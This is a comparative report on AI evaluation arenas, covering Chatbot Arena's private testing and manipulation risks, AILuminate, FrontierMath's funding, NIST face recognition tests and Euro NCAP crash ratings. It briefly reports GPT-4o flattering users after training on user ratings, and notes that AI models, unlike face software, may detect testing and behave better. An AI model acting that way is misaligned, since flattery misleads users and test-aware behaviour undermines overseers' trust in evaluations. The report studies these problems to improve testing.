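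Singh and colleagues had asked for two further rules: a published limit on private variants, such as three at a time, and publication of every score. The 2026 rules include neither. Developers may test as many variants as the system can handle, and only they see the results. The site still gives them the conversations from these tests. The new rules deal with lucky scores, but readers can't tell how many variants a developer tried.

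Outsiders can try to manipulate the ranking too. Using 100,000 old votes on 55 models, Fleisig and colleagues simulated dishonest voting, questions chosen to suit one model, and extra entries that hurt its rivals. Each method could lift some models by 15 to 20 places, and all three together by up to 45. A rise of two or three places often took less than 2% of the votes. The site has defences, including bot detection and limits on votes from one internet address. Although the simulations aren't evidence that anyone has manipulated the ranking, they show that honest organisers and a sound formula aren't enough to protect it when anyone can vote and ask whatever they like.

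### Selling services to the companies it ranks

Chatbot Arena began as a research project with industry sponsors. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the founders' paper on their method, lists among the project's supporters the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, as well as Google and Microsoft, which both had their own models to promote.

SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026) reports that LMArena raised $100 million in May 2025 and another $150 million the following January. The University of California's investment arm co-led the second round. LMArena (2026) said it had begun selling evaluations to AI laboratories and other businesses in September 2025, and named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it worked with. By June 2026, paid evaluations were bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, according to Constantin (2026) in *Arena,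 the AI leaderboard everyone uses*.

So the company now earns money from businesses whose products it ranks. This is a plain conflict of interest, but capture in the strict sense requires that the industry deliberately caused a consistent or repeated turn away from the public purpose.

There is some evidence of the effect. Large developers repeatedly got more private tests, more exposure and more data than small ones. But Singh and colleagues collected their evidence before LMArena sold its first evaluation, so these sales can't have caused what they found. A more likely explanation is that a site that ranks the best models needs their developers to take part. LMArena says it shows leading models more often because users enjoy them.

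The evidence of intent is weaker still. Meta used an option that the site offered, and nothing public shows that it or anyone else demanded the rules that allowed this. Some of the later changes, such as preliminary scores, also go against the interests of large developers. Capture is therefore unproven. The company that runs the site could make the question much easier to judge by publishing how many variants each developer tested, how often the site showed that developer's models and how much the developer paid. If paying customers got more tests or exposure than equally good rivals, the charge of capture would be hard to rebut.

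### Why popularity says little about safety

Even an honest count of votes would be little evidence of whether a model is safe, because voters judge the answers to their own questions. Someone who wants help with a scam will prefer a model that helps over one that refuses, and the scam's victim has no say in that vote. A patient who asks about a dose may not be able to tell a correct answer from a confident mistake. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that these rankings seem to measure how persuasive typical users find the answers to typical questions, rather than how well a model does long and consequential work.

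Averaging also hides rare failures. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in one conversation in 1,000, and users vote against it every time it does. Its win rate against an equal opponent falls from 50% to 49.95%, which lowers its rating by about a third of a point.

Training a model to please people can make it less safe. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said one cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Those ratings came from ChatGPT, not Chatbot Arena, but both systems reward answers that users like.

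### AILuminate: safety grades from a consortium

MLCommons, a consortium of companies, universities and non-profit groups, released AILuminate, a test that measures safety directly, in December 2024. The consortium's members include Google, Meta and Microsoft, and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation helped to develop the test. AILuminate covers twelve kinds of hazard, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, self-harm, breaches of privacy and bad specialist advice. MLCommons wrote about 24,000 prompts, published half of them for practice and kept the other half hidden for the official test. It uses a group of AI models to judge whether each answer breaks the rules for that hazard.

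The result is one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent. A system earns Excellent only if fewer than 0.1% of its answers break the rules. The other grades depend on how the system compares with a reference based on small open models. A system rated Good breaks the rules about as often as the reference does. No system earned Excellent in the first round. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was rated Very Good, GPT-4o was rated Good, and OLMo, a research model from the Allen Institute for AI, was rated Poor.

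This design avoids several of Chatbot Arena's problems. One bad answer in 1,000 would barely affect a model's place in a popularity ranking, but in this design it is the highest rate allowed for the top grade. Broad grades also make small, lucky gains less valuable, except to a system close to a boundary between grades.

But the first version used single prompts, so it provides little evidence about how a model handles a user who keeps trying to get round the safeguards, and none about agents. It also counts a refusal as a safe answer, so a useless model that refuses everything would score very well. Hiding the prompts gives only partial protection, because to test a closed model, MLCommons has to send them to a service that the developer controls and trust the developer not to collect them.

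Consortium membership brings its own conflict of interest, because companies help write and fund a test they will later take. But when several rivals take part, it is harder for one of them to shape the test to suit itself. A greater worry is that they might all prefer to leave out the same hazard. Outside members from universities and civil society are the main protection against that.

### FrontierMath: one developer pays for the test

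FrontierMath shows what can happen when a single developer funds a benchmark. Epoch AI, a research organisation, introduced this set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems in November 2024, when the best models could solve fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25%. Around the same time, Epoch AI revised its FrontierMath paper to disclose that OpenAI had supported the work.

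Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known this. The public also hadn't known that OpenAI could see most of the problems and their solutions. In January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI acknowledged that Epoch had made a mistake. He said its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems.

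Epoch AI later clarified that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch AI was preparing a further check using a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems. The public version of o3 scored only about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025, but this isn't evidence of cheating. OpenAI may have given the model more computing time in its own test, the two tests used different sets of problems, and the released model was not the same as the one OpenAI had tested in December. Because of these differences, the second test can't be used to determine whether access to the problems had helped.

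Epoch AI's mathematicians were independent and their problems were good, but a contract gave the questions to a company with a model to test and kept the arrangement secret from people reading the scores. A tester that pays for its own questions can keep them all from developers, as the US government does in its open tests of face recognition.

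## The US government's open tests of face recognition

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which also houses CAISI, tests face recognition software from developers anywhere in the world. It runs the software on photographs that the developers never see, then publishes the results with each developer's name. Taxpayers fund the tests, and developers pay no fee but cover the cost of preparing their software.

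NIST used to hold a round of tests every two to four years. In 2017 it began accepting software at any time, after companies asked for more frequent tests, according to Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018). The programme was then called the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT). NIST has split it in two, according to the agency's web page *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016, since updated). The Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) tests whether software can tell who somebody is, and the Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) covers other tasks, such as estimating a person's age.

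### How a submission works

A developer first signs a participation agreement that allows NIST to publish the results. It adapts its software to a standard interface, so that NIST can run every entry in the same way, and checks the software with NIST's validation package. It then encrypts the software and sends NIST a download link. NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* describes these steps for video, and the tests on photographs work in much the same way.

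Developers submit their software as a compiled library, which NIST can run without seeing how it works, so their trade secrets stay protected. NIST also keeps the test private by leaving the photographs on its own computers.

NIST takes entries in the order they arrive. The software turns each photograph into a template, a set of numbers that represents the face, and gives each pair of templates a similarity score. NIST can count the software's errors because it has records of who is in each photograph, though these records contain occasional clerical mistakes. It then adds the results to a public table. The developer can submit a new version four months later.

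The table for searches lists every algorithm as well as each developer's best, so a company can't test ten variants and reveal only the one that scored best, as developers could on Chatbot Arena. NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test*, written for a related contest, also rules out anonymous entries. But many entries are prototypes, so a buyer still has to check that the product on sale is the one NIST tested.

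### Two kinds of error

The software makes a false match when it links photographs of two different people, and a false non-match when it fails to link two photographs of the same person. Which error is more common depends on the threshold, the similarity score at which the software declares a match.

Suppose that NIST tests an algorithm on 1,000 pairs of photographs that each show one person and 100,000 pairs that each show two different people. These numbers are invented.

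| Threshold | Same-person pairs rejected | False non-match rate | Different-person pairs accepted | False match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 5 | 0.5% | 100 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 20 | 2% | 1 | 0.001% |

Neither rate means much alone, because software that matched everybody with everybody would never produce a false non-match. NIST therefore sets each algorithm's threshold to give the same false match rate, such as one in 100,000, and compares the false non-match rates.

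That is enough for a passport gate, which compares one traveller with one document. A police search compares one face with everyone in a database, and each comparison is another chance of a false match. If the false match rate is f and the database holds N people, the chance of at least one false match is about

1 − (1 − f)^N.

NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives the example of a database of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. In this example, the software confuses two women once in 100,000 comparisons, two men once in 10 million, and never a woman with a man. A search for a woman who isn't in the database would produce a false match about 18% of the time, compared with 0.8% for a man. The calculation assumes that the software makes each comparison independently, which some search programs don't.

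### The fall in search errors

In April 2014 NIST reported how well software from October 2013 could find a person's mugshot in a database of 1.6 million people. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018) ran exactly the same test on new software in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*.

| What counts as a miss | Best in October 2013 | Best in June 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| The right person isn't the top result | 4.1% | 0.23% |
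| The right person isn't in the top 20 | 2.9% | 0.15% |
| The right person scores below a strict threshold | 9.7% | 1.6% |

(The strict threshold allows a false match in only one in 1,000 searches for people who aren't in the database.)

By then, at least 28 developers had done better than the 2013 leader, mainly because they had replaced their older methods with deep neural networks. Grother and colleagues believe that regular public tests also encourage improvement. This is plausible, but neural networks were improving other kinds of image recognition at the same time. The repeated test is much better evidence of how far errors fell than of why they fell.

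Error rates also varied widely by developer, from a few tenths of a percent to over 50% in the same scenario. Even the best software missed more than 10% of people when it searched a database of 12 million with the strict threshold.

### The 2019 study of sex, age and country of birth

By 2019 people were arguing fiercely in public about racial bias in face recognition. They often cited two studies of software that guesses a person's sex, which is a different task from identifying someone. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, also known as NISTIR 8280, tested face recognition itself, running 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from US arrests, border crossings, visa applications and applications for immigration benefits.

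Only the mugshots had information on race. For the other photos, the team used country of birth instead, and limited the analysis to 24 countries with little long-distance immigration. It also used one threshold per algorithm for everyone, as most real systems do. Many academic studies had held the false match rate constant across groups, which hid the differences between them.

False match rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. With good photographs, they were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Some algorithms from China had low rates for East Asian faces, which suggests training data matters. In US mugshots, American Indians had the highest rates. Women generally had two to five times as many false matches as men, and rates were also higher for children and the elderly.

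False non-match rates usually varied between groups by a factor of less than three, and the pattern depended on the photographs. Black people had the lowest rates in the mugshots, but people born in Africa and the Caribbean had higher rates in the lower-quality border photographs.

Some developers' search software had no detectable difference in false positives between demographic groups, so large differences weren't inevitable. *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), from the technology think tank ITIF, stressed this result. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* also defends the technology, arguing that the rates are small. In its example, the false match rate is 0.1% for black women, ten times the rate for white men.

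That defence works for a passport gate but not for a search. At those rates, by the formula above, searching 1,000 black women for another black woman who is not among them would produce a false match about 63% of the time. The equivalent figure for white men is about 10%. The operator could raise the threshold, but would then miss more of the people it was looking for.

### What developers fixed

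Developers have kept reducing the errors that determine their rank. Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 face verification results reveal wide accuracy gaps across applications* reports that one company, Paravision, is on its 23rd submission. By November 2026, four developers were tied for the lowest false non-match rate on mugshots, 0.20% at a false match rate of one in 100,000. Another twelve had 0.21%.

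Searches have become more accurate too. In August 2026 software from Idemia, a French company, missed 1.11% of people in a database of 12 million, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia PS face biometrics score high accuracy at scale in latest NIST FRTE*. In 2018 the lowest miss rate for a similar search, with an equally strict limit on false matches, was 10.7%.

Progress on the differences between demographic groups has been patchier. Grother and colleagues wrote in 2019 that NIST had been giving developers data on these differences for two years, but that one of developers' main incentives was to reduce false non-matches overall. They planned to report accuracy in a way that would push developers towards equal false match rates across groups. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* now lists each algorithm's lowest and highest false match rates among the groups, and the ratio between them.

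In December 2025 NIST said that some developers had addressed the differences in error rates between demographic groups, but that leading algorithms still generally had uneven rates. In one example from the search test, an algorithm produced false matches for East Asian women about 200 times as often as for Eastern European women. The database held about a third as many Eastern European women, so the difference per comparison was closer to 60 times. For another algorithm, no group's false match rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women. Since some developers can keep the differences this small, buyers have good reason to ask the others why they haven't.

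### The programme at the end of 2026

NIST is making its search test harder because the leading scores on good photographs are now so close. Biometric Update's *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* reports that NIST planned to stop taking search submissions on 30 October 2026 and reopen a month later. The new test would use photographs from more kinds of camera, of more varied quality and taken further apart in time.

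New entrants to the search test must also first pass a one-to-one test, with a false non-match rate of at most 2.5% when the false match rate is one in a million. About three in ten of the algorithms with a published result don't meet that threshold. The requirement should save NIST from running long searches with weak algorithms. But the new photographs will make it harder to compare scores over time, unless NIST also keeps running the old test, as it did in 2018.

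### Who acted on the results

NIST can't make anyone take part, and several companies claiming to offer face recognition did not, according to the 2018 report. However, Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms* says that many public and private buyers expect suppliers to have been through the tests, and that some contracts require it. A developer that refuses may therefore lose sales.

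The 2018 results also gave buyers reason to replace old products. Route Fifty's *Facial recognition shows big improvements* (2018) reported advice that organisations should consider updating their software or inviting rival suppliers to bid.

Legislators can make a test score a legal requirement. Under a 2022 Virginia law, police may use only face recognition software that has achieved at least 98% true positives in a NIST test on relevant photographs, with minimal differences between demographic groups. But a 98% rate means little unless the database size and match threshold are also specified. In 2018, one Microsoft algorithm searching 12 million people ranked the right person first 99.55% of the time, but it found the right person only 84.2% of the time under a strict match threshold.

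Courts seem to have done less. The MacArthur Foundation's *The Faults of Forensic Facial Recognition* summarises a Georgetown University report which found that courts had not held face recognition to the limits that are standard for other forensic technologies. A NIST score would be of limited help to a judge anyway, because it measures average performance and can't show whether a particular match was right.

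Stopping a company from using face recognition has taken a regulator. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission banned Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, from using the technology for five years after its system had produced thousands of false matches. NIST cites the case in its slides, but it had no power to impose the ban.

### Good photographs and bad arrests

Critics object that the test photographs are too good to represent real use. *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores* (Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher, 2025) describes the case of Robert Williams, a black man whom Detroit police wrongly arrested in 2020. Police later blamed the mistake on a poor surveillance image. The paper also cites a review of the London police's live trials, which could confirm only 8 of 42 matches as correct.

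NIST accepts that it doesn't have images with every kind of defect, but replies that the differences in false matches appear even in good portraits. This is a strong defence of the 2019 findings, though it doesn't help a police force that wants to know how often its own cameras will lead to a wrong arrest. Grother and colleagues advise system owners to test on their own images.

The laboratory scores could be right despite the London result, because software with low error rates can still produce mostly wrong alerts when very few of the people scanned are wanted. In an invented example, cameras scan 50,000 people, of whom 10 are wanted. The software recognises 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others, so police get about 59 alerts, of which only 9 are right.

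Police also often use no threshold. The software returns, say, the 50 most similar faces, and an officer picks one. NIST doesn't test the officer, who may make the decisive mistake.

### One country's test of a contested technology

A deeper objection is that better scores may help spread a technology that many people don't want. In *When it Comes to Facial Recognition, There is No Such Thing as a Magic Number*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, Gerchick and Cagle (2024) complain that companies and legislators use misleading scores to justify expanding its use. They argue that face recognition would be dangerous even if it were perfectly accurate.

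NIST's defenders can answer that its tests also gave critics their best evidence of unequal errors, and that without them buyers would have to rely on suppliers' own claims. Both sides have a point. An accuracy test can't settle whether police should scan a crowd, although a high score can easily make that question seem settled.

The United States alone chooses the photographs and the measures, and pays for the work. When government funding lapsed, NIST posted a notice saying that most of its website was not being updated and that nobody would answer submitted forms. There is little sign that NIST has favoured American companies, though. According to Reason, a libertarian magazine, Chinese and Russian companies took the top six places in a 2019 one-to-one test. Foreign developers still have to trust NIST, since they can't inspect the photographs.

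Companies also advertise whichever rank suits them. ROC (2025) called its software the "leading American-made solution", which leaves out foreign competitors. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced "top performance" in the search test. It came first on mugshots, but ninth on photographs from kiosks and 26th on faces in profile.

NIST publishes the full tables, so a buyer can check these claims in minutes. The buyer should also consider whether the gap is large enough to matter. The difference between 0.20% and 0.21% is 100 extra failures in a million comparisons, which matters to a national border agency but hardly at all to an office with 300 employees.

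### What carries over to frontier models

Face recognition tests have definite answers, because two photographs either show the same person or they don't. Some tests of frontier models do too, such as those that check whether an agent has found a hidden piece of text. But there is no answer key for how much a model would help a novice make a weapon, and experts can disagree about whether a reply is harmful.

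NIST can also run a face recognition library on its own computers. An arena could do the same with open-weight models, but developers of closed models are unlikely to send their weights to several governments. Testing through a developer's online service could reveal the test questions to the developer, as it could with AILuminate. A sealed computer that neither side can open alone might protect both the weights and the questions, but it would be expensive.

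Face recognition tests are easy to repeat because the software needs only a second or two per photograph and its score doesn't depend on clever prompting. By contrast, a single attempt at one of UK AISI's simulated attacks can take 100 million tokens. Face recognition software also doesn't detect that it is being tested and behave better as a result.

NIST's independence depends partly on how many developers it tests. Its 2019 study included 99, so no single company could do much damage by leaving. An arena for frontier models would have only a handful of developers to test, and if one left, the results could be missing the most important model.

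An arena could easily adopt several of NIST's rules. It could keep its questions private, limit how often developers submit, and publish every version's result by name. It could also compare errors as NIST does, by measuring how often models give harmful help when each refuses the same share of harmless requests, at least where developers let testers adjust the safeguards. A model then couldn't score well by refusing everything, as it could on AILuminate.

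Publishing results by developer name would probably work less well for safety than it did for accuracy. Buyers of face recognition want fewer missed matches, and developers across the industry have reduced them. A false match often harms someone who didn't choose the product, and only some developers have closed the gaps in false match rates. Many of the worst risks from frontier models would also fall on people who aren't customers.

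## Crash-test ratings for cars

The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) crashes new cars from many makers under common rules and gives each model up to five stars. It does this without the power to ban a car or order a recall, so it comes close to a shared evaluation arena for cars. People who buy a car usually ride in it, so they have a personal reason to care how it performs in a crash test.

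### The first results

In the mid-1990s, European law required only one full-scale crash test, in which the whole front of the car hit a rigid block. The test checked only whether the steering column moved too far towards the driver. According to *The European New Car Assessment Programme* (van Ratingen, Williams and colleagues, 2016), a history by people from Euro NCAP and its members, government researchers had already developed more realistic tests, but carmakers didn't have to pass them. The US government had been publishing crash-test results since 1979. In November 1996 the Swedish road authority, the international federation of motoring clubs (FIA) and a consumer-testing group joined Britain's transport department in a European programme.

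Euro NCAP published its first results, for seven small cars, on 4 February 1997. The Ford Fiesta did best, with three stars out of four. The Rover 100 got one star, and Rover stopped selling it within months. What Car?'s *The history of Euro NCAP crash tests* says the results had put off too many buyers, though the design dated from 1980 and was probably near the end of its production anyway.

Car makers attacked the tests, saying that no car could ever earn four stars and, according to The AA's *AA celebrates 20 years of Euro NCAP* (2017), that cars would have to be built like battering rams to pass. Five months later the Volvo S40 earned four stars. Hobbs and McDonough, who helped build the programme, report in *Development of the European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP)* that by 1998 the industry was helping to develop it and many makers were already improving their cars.

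### Who runs it and who pays

Euro NCAP is an association under Belgian law. By 2016 its twelve members included six national governments, the regional government of Catalonia, motoring clubs, a consumer federation and an insurers' research centre, but no car makers.

Each member pays for at least one test a year, and makers often pay for tests of their own models. This resembles the conflict of interest at LMArena, which sells services to the developers it ranks, but paying gives a car maker less advantage. Under Euro NCAP's *Vehicle Selection, Specification, Testing and Retesting Protocol* (2025), whoever nominates a model agrees to pay for both the tests and the publication of the result. A maker may ask for a retest after a bad result only if it finds the cause, changes its production line, updates the cars it has already sold and pays for the work. It can run any number of private crash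 tests beforehand, but they help its rating only if they lead to a better car.

Sponsors normally choose the laboratory, which is a weaker point because it gives the laboratory a commercial reason to please them. Euro NCAP has the final say, and after three consecutive tests at one laboratory a make has to use a different one.

### Why a maker can't easily refuse

In its early years, Euro NCAP usually bought its test cars anonymously from ordinary dealers. It still can, but it also picks cars at random from factories and distribution centres. The test car must be a normal production model with only standard safety equipment. If inspectors find a prototype part, the maker has to pay for a new test, and Euro NCAP selects test cars for the maker's next two models by stricter methods, such as taking them from dealers' stock.

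Makers have some influence over timing. They want a rating ready when a car launches, and testing that early requires their help because dealers don't yet have the car to sell. But if a model is still unrated six months after the first cars are registered, a member can pay to have it tested. A maker can therefore delay a bad result but not prevent it, and buyers don't have to guess what a missing rating means.

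An institute can likewise download an open-weight AI model without asking anyone. But a hosted model runs on computers the developer controls, so the developer could change it overnight or close the institute's account, and an unreleased model isn't on sale.

Cars are becoming slightly more like hosted models because their safety now depends partly on software. Euro NCAP therefore records which software version it tested and needs technical data from the manufacturer for parts of the assessment. If a Euro NCAP member sponsors the test and the manufacturer withholds the data, that part scores zero. An arena could apply the same rule to developers that withhold information, if it had enough access to test everything else.

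### From dummies to stars

In the original frontal test, a car travelling at 64 km/h hit a crushable barrier with 40% of its front. Hobbs and McDonough equate this to a crash between two similar cars at about 55 km/h. Accident data suggested that protecting people at that speed would address just under half of serious and fatal casualties. In the side test, a 950 kg trolley hit the driver's door at 50 km/h.

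Sensors in the dummies measured forces on the body. Each of the two tests covered four body regions, such as the head or chest, and each region earned up to four points, for a combined maximum of 32. A car with 20 points got three stars. Inspectors also deducted points for dangers the sensors happened not to record. Euro NCAP didn't convert scores into a risk of death, because it doubted that people would agree on how to weigh a rare fatal injury against a common minor one.

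Euro NCAP has given each car a single overall rating since 2009. Its current *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026) divides the assessment into four stages, each scored out of 100. To earn a given number of stars, a car has to reach a threshold in every stage, so its weakest result usually decides its rating. The thresholds for safe driving and crash avoidance are reduced in 2026 to give makers time to adapt, and the one for safe driving stays reduced in 2027.

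| Stage | Car's score | Needed for five stars in 2026 | Needed from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe driving (such as monitoring the driver's attention) | 62 | 60 | 80 |
| Crash avoidance (such as automatic braking) | 74 | 70 | 80 |
| Crash protection | 92 | 80 | 80 |
| Post-crash safety (such as help for rescuers) | 85 | 80 | 80 |

This car earns five stars in 2026. With the same scores in 2028, it would get three, because 62 falls in the three-star band and can be raised by at most five points from a neighbouring stage. Euro NCAP also calculates a weighted average, but uses it only to choose the best cars of the year. For this car it is 81.7, which would hide the weak first score. Autotouring (2026) reports that a real car, BMW's iX3, has earned five stars but would miss them under the 2028 thresholds.

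Star ratings are simple but easy to misread. Five stars in one year may not mean the same as five stars in another. The original ratings also compared cars only with others of similar size, so they didn't show that people in a small five-star car are likely to fare worse than those in a large one if the two collide.

### Do more stars mean fewer injuries?

Counting injuries per car would be a poor way to check the ratings, because cautious people may buy safer cars. Lie and Tingvall (2002), in *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?*, partly avoided this problem by studying Swedish crashes between two cars from 1994 to early 2000. Both drivers were in the same collision, so the other car served as a comparison. For each star rating, they calculated

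R = (both drivers hurt + only the rated car's driver hurt) / (both drivers hurt + only the other driver hurt).

For severe and fatal injuries in crashes involving a four-star car, this gives (20 + 11) / (20 + 28) ≈ 0.65. The driver of the four-star car was severely injured or killed about two-thirds as often as the other driver.

| Rating | Crashes with a severe or fatal injury | R | R without the effect of weight |
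|---|---|---|---|
| Unrated | 1,227 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Two stars | 226 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Three stars | 267 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Four stars | 59 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The last column matters because people in heavier cars usually fare better. The three-star cars weighed 190 kg more on average than the two-star cars, which explains part of their advantage. After adjustment for weight, each extra star was associated with a 12% lower risk of severe or fatal injury, but with no clear benefit for minor injuries.

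The four-star group was small, so the 95% confidence interval for its unadjusted R is wide, about 0.47 to 0.89 by the usual formula for matched pairs. If the three- and four-star cars are combined, chance is unlikely to explain their advantage over the others.

A link between star ratings and survival still doesn't show that designing a car for the test makes it safer. Lie and Tingvall warn that manufacturers that take safety seriously may make cars that do well in both the laboratory and real crashes. They also caution against using the result to predict how any single model will perform. Lie worked for the Swedish road authority, one of Euro NCAP's founding members, so an evaluation by someone with no stake in the programme would be stronger evidence.

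Later Swedish results mostly agree. Using ratings that the insurer Folksam bases on real crashes, Lie, Kullgren and Tingvall (2005), in *Comparison of Euro NCAP test results with Folksam car model safety ratings*, again found a 12% lower risk of severe or fatal injury per star, and a 7% lower risk of death or long-term disability. In another comparison of two-car crashes, drivers of five-star cars had a 23% (±8 percentage points) lower risk of serious or fatal injury than drivers of two-star cars. That is somewhat less than the 32% expected if each of the three extra stars cut the risk by 12%.

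Some studies have found no link between crash-test ratings and injuries or deaths. In one, drivers whose cars had middling scores for head protection were not significantly more likely to suffer a serious head injury in a frontal crash than drivers of the best-rated cars. But for one of the middling groups, the estimated odds ranged from 0.2 to 1.7 times those in the best-rated cars, so the study could have missed a large benefit. In the United States, *Factors associated with mortality in rear-seated adult passengers* found no association between side-impact ratings and deaths among adults in the back seat. That study covered only fatal crashes, so it left out any crash in which a good car had saved everyone involved. Of the 621 passengers in its side-impact analysis, 172 were in rated cars.

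### Designing to the test

Carmakers can read Euro NCAP's test procedures in advance and are supposed to design for them. This is less of a problem than it would be for a language model, which can memorise the answers, because a car needs physical protection to pass a crash test. But a carmaker can limit that protection to the parts of the car that the test covers.

For example, the seating rules mean that a dummy's knees always hit the same small areas of the dashboard. According to van Ratingen and colleagues, carmakers generally kept those areas clear of hazards but often left hard structures in other places that real people's knees could hit. Euro NCAP therefore inspects the whole area that knees can reach and deducts points for hazards the dummy missed.

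A larger gap appeared in the United States. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, introduced a "small overlap" test. Only the outer 25% of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a barrier at 40 mph, so the impact largely misses the main crash structure. By 2016 thirteen makers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of them then earned a good rating.

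IIHS then crashed seven small SUVs, all with good driver-side ratings, on the passenger's side. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that only the Hyundai Tucson did well enough in this test for a good rating. Three were acceptable, two were marginal and the Toyota RAV4 was poor. The crash pushed up to 13 inches further into the RAV4 than the driver-side test had, and the passenger's door came open. Two of the SUVs had visibly different structures on the two sides. Another two looked symmetrical but also held up much worse on the passenger's side, so an inspection without a crash would have missed the problem.

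IIHS was partly responsible, since it had encouraged carmakers to improve the driver's side first if that let them improve more models quickly. That was reasonable, because every car has a driver, but the rating did not measure protection on the passenger's side.

IIHS began publishing passenger-side ratings in 2017 and required a good or acceptable rating for its top award the next year, as FenderBender's *IIHS Rates Five Small SUVs Good* (2018) reports. In April 2018, five of seven newly tested small SUVs were rated good, one marginal and one poor. These were different models from the first seven, so the comparison is rough. InsuranceNewsNet's *Passenger-Side Tests of Midsize SUVs Reveal Some Major Flaws* reports that, in later tests, some midsize SUVs still protected passengers much less well than others.

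IIHS also tried an older test, with 40% overlap, on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and the Honda CR-V, and both did well. IIHS explained that makers sell many models worldwide, and countries that drive on the left run this test on the other side of the car. No other organisation ran the small overlap test, so makers had no similar reason to protect both sides. This is a good reason to let an arena's members vary some of their tests, even though identical tests are easier to compare.

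### The law beneath the stars

In Europe a carmaker can't sell a new model until it has type approval, which shows that the model meets the legal requirements. Euro NCAP won't test a car without this approval. SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute, says a car that merely meets the legal requirements gets no stars.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement in safety came from the law and how much from the ratings. New European laws on frontal and side crashes took effect in October 1998, only 20 months after the first star ratings. The legal frontal test was almost the same as Euro NCAP's, but at a lower speed. Ward, in *Crashing Cars To Save Lives*, credits the legal standards with halving deaths among vehicle occupants in Europe. He headed Global NCAP, a charity that promotes crash-test ratings worldwide, so he had little reason to play down the effect of ratings. But roads, driving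 habits and seat-belt use also changed, so the whole fall in deaths can't be credited to either the law or the ratings.

The effect of the ratings is easiest to see in equipment that the law didn't require. Euro NCAP began rewarding insistent seat-belt reminders in 2002, and they were becoming common by 2004. A study in several European cities found that cars with these reminders had about 80% fewer unbelted drivers than similar cars without them. Curtain airbags, which protect the head in side crashes, also became normal without a law requiring them.

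For years Euro NCAP tested only the best-selling version of each model. Some makers sold versions with less safety equipment in parts of central and eastern Europe, where sales were too small to determine which version Euro NCAP tested. This was legal and didn't affect their star ratings. In 2007 Euro NCAP began requiring makers to fit equipment more widely if it counted towards the rating, and by 2012 they had to make it standard across the EU.

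Ratings can also change faster than laws. Euro NCAP updates its requirements every three years, and its secretary general told WardsAuto that the US government's rating programme is "hamstrung" because its decisions must go through Congress. Sometimes a rating builds on a legal requirement. Since 2022, European law has required new types of car to have a system that helps drivers keep to the speed limit, and in 2026 Euro NCAP began checking on real roads whether these systems identify the limit correctly, according to ETSC's *Euro NCAP* (2026).

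In India, crash-test ratings quickly changed what some carmakers sold, even with little law to support them, but buyers who looked mainly at price remained unprotected. In January 2014, before Indian law required this kind of crash test, Global NCAP tested five popular small cars without airbags, and all five got zero stars for adult protection. Volkswagen stopped selling its Polo without airbags in India, and a version with two airbags earned four stars. In 2018, Tata's Nexon became the first car made and sold in India to earn five stars. But many cheap cars still came without airbags until 2019, when the law made one compulsory for the driver.

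### Pedestrians don't choose the car

Occupant ratings worked well because they were simple and concerned the buyer's own safety. A family could compare two cars without knowing anything about chest compression, and choosing the higher-rated one protected them. A maker that improved its score could hope to sell more cars.

Euro NCAP also rated pedestrian protection from the start, which shows what happens when the harm falls on people outside the car. Hobbs and McDonough report that most early cars did so badly that Euro NCAP soon let carmakers choose nearly half the test points on the car's front, so that those who had made some improvement could get credit for it. In 2002 the industry reached a voluntary agreement with the European Commission that left out the best available tests. The Commission later called the industry's response "very poor". By then only one car had earned four stars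 for pedestrian protection and fewer than 7% had earned three, although five stars for occupant protection had become typical. The Commission expected improvement only once a new law took effect.

Cars with better pedestrian scores would have caused fewer lasting injuries. *The correlation between pedestrian injury severity in real-life crashes and Euro NCAP* compared Swedish pedestrians hit by one-star and two-star cars on roads with limits of up to 50 km/h. Those hit by two-star cars had a 17% lower risk of some permanent impairment and a 38% lower risk of more serious impairment. Buyers could look up the pedestrian stars, but that gave makers too little reason to redesign their bumpers and bonnets.

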